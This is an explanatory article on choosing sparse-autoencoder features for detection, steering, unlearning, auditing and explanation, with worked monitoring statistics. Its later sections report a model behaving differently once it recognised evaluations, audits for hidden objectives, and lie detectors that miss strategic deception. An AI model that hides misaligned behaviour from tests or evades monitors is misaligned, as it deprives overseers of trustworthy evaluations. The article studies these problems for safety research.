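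The result doesn't show which property failed. The dictionary may have lacked a feature for harmful intent, which would be a failure of completeness. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the linear probe combines many weaker signals. The linear probe did slightly worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

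Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose or exclude features by their meaning. The o1 experiment with "living room" was a small version of this, and it helped only a little.

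A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the lead researchers of the 113-task study, gave more specific reasons why even an ideal SAE could perform worse than an ordinary probe. The study used the same layer for every task, but some concepts may not correspond to any direction in that layer. A complex concept may also consist of a larger number of simple concepts than a sparse probe is allowed to use. An ordinary probe can still detect such concepts by combining many weak clues.

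Artificial data avoid part of this objection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on activations built from known concepts, and the probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. A linear method could clearly find the concepts, so much of the gap was due to the SAE. But they tested the probes only on the 4,096 most common concepts, and probes may do less well on rare ones.

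The gap also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the study's validation tests for that task. But the SAE learned separate features for clean and auxiliary detector activity without using labels. Principal component analysis, which also needs no labels, merged the two into one direction.

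### Finding faults in data

Features also helped researchers find mistakes in the datasets used to test them. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. Some of the linear probe's success on unfamiliar data therefore came from fixing a problem that the SAE had exposed.

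Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A feature can therefore detect a label well even if it is unrelated to the label's meaning. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find cues of AI-written text and builds classifiers from them. People can check whether the cues in such a detector are accidents of the dataset, if the feature descriptions are accurate.

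Ordinary probes could find the same fault. When the researchers ran the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that features made such problems considerably easier to find, partly because public websites already list feature descriptions and examples. It also suggests that a probe might reveal only the most important cue and hide the second or third.

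In another dataset, people had labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on several sentences labelled "grammatical" that contained errors. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than a classifier trained on the original labels, which makes sense because the SAE had learned the feature without seeing those labels. The vote is an imperfect standard, though, and an earlier check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement.

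### Generating hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) turned this kind of discovery into a general method. For example, given thousands of headlines and the number of readers who clicked on each, the method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. The features need no causal connection to a language model's output, because the question is what readers click on.

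The theory behind the method shows how errors in a feature affect the hypothesis. Let Y be the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1. For an event E, which can be that the feature is active (A) or that the described concept is present (C), the separation score is

$$S(E)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid E]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{not }E]\,\right|$$

Movva and colleagues prove that

$$S(C)\;\ge\; S(A)-\frac{1-\min(\text{sensitivity},\ \text{specificity})}{\min\big(P(\text{not }C),\ P(\text{not }A)\big)}$$

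If headlines that activate a feature have an average outcome of 0.6 and the others average 0.3, the feature's separation, S(A), is 0.3. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines. Then the concept's separation is at least 0.3 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.19. If sensitivity is only 50%, the lower limit is negative and does not guarantee any positive separation.

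A hypothesis can still be true when the formula gives no guarantee, and researchers can check it without the feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that once a concept has a name, a person or a language model can label the texts for it directly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 headlines express surprise and the feature fires on only 100 of those 500. It would miss 80% of the instances if used as a detector, but 100 clear examples may be enough to identify the concept. The researcher then labels all 10,000 headlines and compares the 500 that express surprise with the rest. If the description is wrong, this comparison will probably show no effect.

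Specificity matters more than sensitivity here, because a feature that fires on a mixture of topics gives the language model no clear pattern to describe. Completeness matters too, because later checks can't make up for missing features. If no feature responds to surprise, for example, surprise won't be among the hypotheses, and the researcher will have no sign that anything is missing.

On headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. The method was also more than ten times as fast as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, at less than a tenth of the cost. A significant hypothesis may still reflect some other variable. For example, surprising headlines may get more clicks because they tend to cover a popular topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation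 for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such variables when selecting features.

### Examining a model's behaviour

The same approach can show how one model's answers differ from another's. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as tags on each answer and looks for tags that are more common in one model's answers than in another's. An earlier post on the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models did. Some of the other differences were minor, such as putting code in backticks or producing corrupted characters.

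This method tests whether a description fits the answers, but it doesn't show what caused them. The features describe the text, and the SAE can belong to a different model from the one that wrote it. A team could use the method to learn that a new model gives more disclaimers than its predecessor, but not which internal features produce them or whether the model would behave differently in situations outside the sample.

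Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Interventions supported this explanation. The "rabbit" feature had to be narrow, because a feature that fired on any animal wouldn't have shown which word the model was planning.

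Marks and his colleagues tested discovery in a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Marks later said that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, was a good baseline. He took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised. A successful audit with features is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs if the team could have searched the training data instead.

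Anyone examining a single answer will mostly see features that fire often, and these tend to be the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores fell as features became more frequent, at every level of sparsity they tried. They recommend reporting an average weighted by how often each feature fires, alongside the ordinary one. Suppose 990 features each fire on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, while ten each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the weighted average is only 0.21. The team also changed the sparsity penalty to discourage features that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens, which largely removed them and only slightly increased reconstruction error. They were unsure whether the new SAEs were better overall, because the frequent features may represent something real that is hard to describe.

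### Making a model forget

Removing knowledge from a model requires a feature that both detects the relevant content well and causally affects the model's output. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used multiple-choice questions, keeping only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers. In the smaller set-up they describe in detail, 172 of 1,273 questions remained.

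One feature fired on text about evolution, natural selection and mutations, and on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Ablating it had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. When the researchers set the feature to about −20 wherever it was active, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. The feature was easy to describe and active in the right place, but the model didn't depend on it for the correct answer, and the wrong answer came from pushing the activations in the opposite direction.

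A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, and so be wrong in about 18 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. This model was wrong in 19, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. It is unclear whether the intervention removed the information or replaced it with something false. The method changes only the activations, so the knowledge also remained in the model's weights.

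For the other model, the researchers picked features that were common in text about bioweapons and rare in ordinary text, and set 10, 20 or 50 of them to negative values at once. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method harmed answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less, so which method is better depends partly on which side effects matter to the user.

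Farrell and colleagues also replaced each chosen feature's direction with a random feature's direction, while still using the original feature to decide when to intervene. In one model, this made unlearning much less effective, so the direction mattered. In the other, random directions worked about as well. The chosen features in that model may have acted only as detectors, and any large enough disturbance would have disrupted the answer.

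Researchers have continued to work on unlearning with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Smith and colleagues see unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images, as one of the more promising applications of SAEs.

### Removing a misleading cue

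In SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a person uses feature descriptions to repair a classifier. The main test uses the classifier described earlier, which learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. The person inspects the features that affect the classifier most and ablates those that seem irrelevant to profession. If accuracy on the balanced biographies improves, the descriptions led the person to features that carried the gender cue.

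When Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a benchmark, they ranked features by

$$I_a=(\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{P})\,(\bar f_a^{\,+}-\bar f_a^{\,-})$$

Here **P** contains the classifier's weights, $\mathbf{d}_a$ is the feature's direction, and the last bracket is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two classes. A feature ranks highly only if the classifier is sensitive to its direction and the feature is more active on one class than on the other.

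A language model, instead of a person, judged what each feature was about. It agreed moderately with 60 hand-labelled examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It often rated related features as unrelated. In SHIFT, this mistake can lead to the removal of features that the classifier needs, so the researchers counted even a weak relation to profession as a reason to keep a feature.

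SAEs scored similarly with and without the judge (correlation 0.81). The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features, and is a weaker test of whether the descriptions are good enough to guide a person. The faster version without a judge also uses gender labels to find the features, so it loses the main advantage of SHIFT, which is that a person can remove a cue without labelled examples of it.

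Missing features also limit SHIFT, because users can't ablate a cue that no feature represents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports better results with an SAE trained for a narrow subject area than with a general-purpose one. The additional features accounted for some of the activity that the general SAE had left in its reconstruction error.

Later work solved the same task much more simply, by deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, concluded that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on more complicated cues. He still thinks features could help when people can't collect examples that separate the unwanted cue from the intended one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen often, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into creating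 data instead.

### How far the cases generalise

The two main negative reports on detection are not independent. They share two researchers, and both relied mainly on SAEs from the same public collection and on layer 20 of versions of Gemma-2-9B, a model from 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, so a fault in one set of SAEs is a less likely explanation for the negative results. Newer SAE designs did slightly better in their tests, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

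The positive results on hypothesis generation have a similar weakness. The five researchers who developed the method also wrote the position paper that presents discovery as the main strength of SAEs, and they tested the method on the kind of problem they had designed it for. Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they hoped SAEs would have an advantage, so their negative result is more informative than one on an arbitrary task.

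The baselines also differ too much to rank the uses against each other. Farrell and colleagues compared features with a specialised unlearning method, whereas *Sparse Feature Circuits* compared them with ablating neurons, and a simpler competing method appeared only later. Features may therefore have succeeded in one use and failed in another partly because researchers did not search equally hard for alternatives.

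## How to choose which property comes first

A feature that works well for one purpose can be useless for another, so a team can't say which property matters most until it knows what it will use the feature for. It can then choose in five steps:

1. Name the decision that the feature will inform, such as whether to block a request.
2. Name the error that would cost most in that decision.
3. Set a minimum for each property the decision depends on, and drop any feature that falls short.
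4. Rank the remaining features by the property that governs the costly error.
5. Test the best candidates on fresh data, against the simplest method that could do the same job.

Setting a minimum score for each property is safer than using a weighted average, because in an average a very clear description can make up for a sensitivity of 10%. Above the minimum, a higher score on a property should count in a feature's favour only if that property determines the risk of the error you most need to avoid.

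A minimum is only useful if poor features fail it. The soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had average interpretability scores close to 0.9, so a minimum of 0.8 would exclude few of their features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training such restricted SAEs as a routine check, and a team could set its minimum above the scores these SAEs reach.

Tests of specificity should include near misses. *Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on a website about the validity of interpretability claims, says that a "deception" feature, for example, should not activate on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical statements. It adds that the feature might instead respond to long sentences, or to formal language with negation, so a team should test other labels too. For steering, it recommends measuring fluency and factual accuracy at every strength, because steering a feature can have several effects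 besides the intended one.

### A monitor with numbers

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and wants an alarm for the harmful ones. Feature A fires on 60% of harmful requests and 0.01% of harmless ones, so it misses 400 harmful requests and raises about 100 false alarms. Feature B fires on 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so it misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. About 86% of A's alarms are correct, compared with 9% of B's. The company would choose A if it ranked the features by specificity and B if it ranked them by sensitivity.

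The relative cost of the two errors settles the choice. B avoids 350 misses at the price of 9,890 extra false alarms, so it is better only if a miss costs more than about 28 false alarms. In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, s a feature's sensitivity and φ the share of harmless requests on which it fires. B is better when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{(1-p)(\varphi_B-\varphi_A)}{p\,(s_B-s_A)}$$

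The break-even point depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. It rises to about 283 false alarms per miss if one request in 10,000 is harmful, and falls to 2.8 if one in 100 is. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, B would seem better even if a miss were only 3% as bad as a false alarm. A team that uses such a set to choose between features will therefore tend to pick one that raises too many alarms in real use.

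The company could also combine the features, or pass B's alarms to a person or a slower model for a second check. In the table, A and B fire independently within both harmful and harmless requests. The second check confirms 90% of B's alarms on harmful requests and 5% of its alarms on harmless ones, and each check counts as a hundredth of a false alarm. The last two columns give the total loss, measured in false alarms.

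| Alarm rule | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| B | 50 | 9,990 | 10,490 | 14,990 |
| A or B fires | 20 | 10,089 | 10,289 | 12,089 |
| Both fire | 430 | 1 | 4,301 | 43,001 |
| B, then a second check | 145 | 500 | 2,059 | 15,109 |

With these figures, the second check has the lowest total as long as one miss counts as much as about 2 to 76 false alarms. The second check can't catch a harmful request that B missed, so B needs high sensitivity, while the second check supplies the specificity. The company needs to measure the second check's error rates on requests that B flagged, because harmless requests that activate B probably resemble harmful ones. A check that correctly clears 95% of random harmless requests may clear far fewer of these.

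A and B may also not be independent. If both respond to the same obvious wording, they will miss the same requests, and using both gains little. Absorption can make combining features more useful. If narrower features have taken over exactly the 400 requests that A misses, four of them might each catch 100 of those requests and fire on 0.01% of harmless ones. An alarm on any of the five features would then catch all 1,000 harmful requests with about 500 false alarms, catching more than B with fewer false alarms. Real features won't fit together this neatly, and finding the right group requires labelled examples.

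Testing a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a feature raises no false alarms on n harmless requests, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is about 3/n. The company would need about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms to support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%.

A feature used as a monitor needs only enough interpretability for a reviewer to understand what an alarm means. It doesn't need a causal connection, because the alarm doesn't change the model. A feature with no causal role may be tracking a coincidental pattern in the data, but testing it on requests from a different source checks for that directly. Since the company has labels, it should use a probe as the baseline, because probes did better than features in earlier comparisons. The probe's threshold is adjustable, so the company should compare the probe and the feature according to how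 it weighs false alarms against missed detections.

### Steering, removal, auditing and explanation

The other four uses involve different costly errors:

| Use | Costly error | Comes first | Needs a minimum | Can be waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Wrong effect, or damage to the rest of the text | Causal connection, when the feature is added | Interpretability | Sensitivity |
| Removal | The knowledge or behaviour survives | Causal connection, across all instances | Specificity | Interpretability, if there are labels |
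| Auditing for unknown problems | Overlooking a problem | Interpretability, in a dictionary that is as complete as possible | Specificity | Sensitivity and causal connection |
| Explaining a mechanism | A convincing but false account | Causal connection, at normal strengths | Interpretability and specificity | Sensitivity on other texts |

**Steering.** A team that wants to steer a model should rank features by their effect on the output at the strength it plans to use, since the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to that effect. If the team adds the feature's direction at every token, it doesn't matter when the feature would have fired by itself. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* contrasts steering with monitoring. A feature for human flourishing might be usable for steering at ten times its maximum activation, whereas a code-error feature that also fires weakly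 on irrelevant text would be a poor trigger for shutting down an AI. The team should compare the results of steering with those of prompting the model.

**Removal.** Ablating a feature has no effect on inputs where the feature is inactive, so its causal effect depends partly on its sensitivity. One feature will seldom cover every instance, so a team should judge sets of features by what the model can still do after they are ablated, including on reworded questions. The features also need a minimum level of specificity, because suppressing them on unrelated text damages other abilities. Descriptions of the features are unnecessary if labelled examples can identify them, but a person who has no labels, as in SHIFT, relies on the descriptions. The team should also compare the feature-based method with retraining the model or cleaning its data.

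**Auditing.** Completeness comes first because the error that matters is overlooking a problem, but nobody can measure completeness for concepts that nobody has named. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* checked it roughly by comparing the safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed for two Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Only 7 of the 22 features listed for the 1-million-feature SAE had a related feature in the list for the 34-million-feature SAE. The lists were not exhaustive, and a commenter expected to find more matches in the full dictionary. Still, a team that searches a single dictionary may miss a problem that another would have revealed. One way to test the whole auditing procedure is to plant a known problem in a model, ask auditors to find it, and compare their results with those from text search.

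A few clear instances are enough to reveal a problem, so low sensitivity does little harm at this stage. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used features to examine which responses people prefer in chatbot training data. It found that people often preferred toxic responses.

To explain a mechanism, a team should test the feature by ablating it or by making small changes within its usual range, because strong steering may show only what the model does in unusual states. Specificity matters because a vague feature leaves several explanations open. Sensitivity matters only on the texts that the explanation covers. As a baseline, the team can ablate other features that fire about as often and as strongly.

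Even a good ablation result can fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Researchers who look at different pathways can reach incompatible explanations. The paper recommends more targeted interventions to distinguish between these explanations.

### Picking the best of thousands by chance

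Ranking thousands of features and taking the best one favours lucky features as well as good ones. Suppose 10,000 features have nothing to do with harm, and each has a 50% chance of matching the label on any given example. On 20 examples, about 13 of them will get at least 17 right, and about two will get at least 18 right. A team that looked only at the top-ranked feature would report an accuracy of 90% or more, although the feature's accuracy on new examples would be 50%.

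*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They tested many points in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the problem in a BERT language model with random weights. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the network and tests many directions in its activations for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment. Some directions passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

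False-discovery control adjusts the threshold to the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values of m features from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

It then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. The value q is the average share of false discoveries that the team will tolerate. With 10,000 features and q = 0.1, accepting 50 requires the 50th smallest p-value to be at most 0.0005. If nearly all the features were irrelevant, about five would reach that level by chance, which is a tenth of the 50. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and this may not hold for features that split a concept between them.

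Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to allow for correlated features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but that the researcher generates without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives both versions. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to feature j and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the copy, the feature's score is

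$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of features scoring below −t is an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above t. The method raises t until that estimate plus one, divided by the number of features it would accept, is at most q.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in an SAE of Pythia-70M, a very small model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At q = 0.1, the method accepted 129 features. A feature can fail because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so the result doesn't show that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar concludes they are. The guarantee for the 129 requires the copies to match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-shaped distribution,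 but many SAE features are exactly zero on much of the text.

A researcher may prefer to limit the number of false discoveries rather than their average share. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, limits the probability of making k or more. For example, with k = 5 and a limit of 5%, the chance of five or more false discoveries is at most about 5%. The method turns about 10,000 SAE features into yes-or-no indicators for each text and tests them together, for instance to see which topics people mention more often after receiving some information. A language model then describes the selected features from the researcher's own texts, and the method checks these descriptions on held-out texts. Carlson generates new descriptions because ready-made ones are usually poor on a new kind of text.

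Passing such a test shows only that a feature is associated with the label. With enough data, a feature can pass even if it is barely better than chance or has no effect on the model. A probe on the random BERT network's activations classified sentiment better than chance, so an association can also be real without having been learned. Correcting for multiple tests can't fix this, but running the same analysis on a network with random weights gives a suitable comparison. False-discovery control is therefore best for making the shortlist. The team then checks the shortlisted features against its minimums and tests them on fresh data, which stops being fresh if the team keeps changing its choice after seeing the results.

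### Rival views on priority

Not everyone agrees that the order should depend on the use. Peng and colleagues make the best case for putting description first. They observe that detection, steering and unlearning, where simpler methods have beaten SAEs, start from a known concept. In hypothesis generation, or in working out how a model plans a rhyme, the concept is what researchers are trying to find. An SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't do. An unreliable feature also does less harm in discovery, where later checks can catch its errors, than in detection or steering.

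Peng and colleagues accept that someone might consider known concepts more important, and that SAEs may yet become competitive on them. A clear description can also mislead. If the finding is about texts, such as which headlines get clicks, the later check is enough. If it is about the model's own reasoning, labelling texts won't show that the model used the concept, so putting description first works only until someone makes a causal claim.

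In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the case for putting causal effect first. If two numbers in a model's activations are always equal and later layers use only the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. They prove more generally that if activations never vary in some direction across ordinary texts, those texts don't determine the effect of moving the activations in that direction. Two models could produce the same results on every such text and respond differently to the intervention.

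Their alternative is to estimate the effect from the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each activation:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations. Computing the gradient estimate takes one backward pass per prompt. In four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored so low partly because it read only the last token, and many of the features fired earlier. In those cases it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. They also found that sets of features chosen by the gradient had larger effects on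 new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. But at five times a feature's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most features, so strong steering still needs a direct test.

The argument for ranking features by causal effect is convincing for steering, removal and explanation, but it gives no reason to rank a monitor's features that way. Ranking by causal effect also requires someone to name the output of interest first, which an auditor may be unable to do. Even when a feature has a large effect, that effect may not match the feature's description.

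Researchers who put detection accuracy first would train a probe wherever labels exist. For known concepts, the evidence favours probes, and Peng and colleagues attribute this advantage to the information lost in an SAE's reconstruction. But a probe can only detect concepts that somebody has labelled, and it can detect information that the model doesn't use.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, argues that the intended use of a feature should decide which property comes first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy any application needed. It now recommends picking a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and trying simple methods such as prompts and probes before complicated ones. One of its examples is an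 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simpler method. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but prefers to build a dataset when it already knows what it wants to study.

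*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that improving a metric is different from explaining a model. It argues that if researchers continue only the work that beats simple baselines, they will drop work that teaches them something about models but doesn't improve the metric. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly doubts that anyone could have justified Newton's or Darwin's research by its expected uses. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but replies that a task can test understanding, for example by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts the result of a new experiment.

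That reply answers most of the objection for a team choosing a feature, because explaining a mechanism is then one more use, with its own serious error to avoid. A badly chosen task is the greater danger. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so the fresh data in the last step should include lies that the model never admits to.
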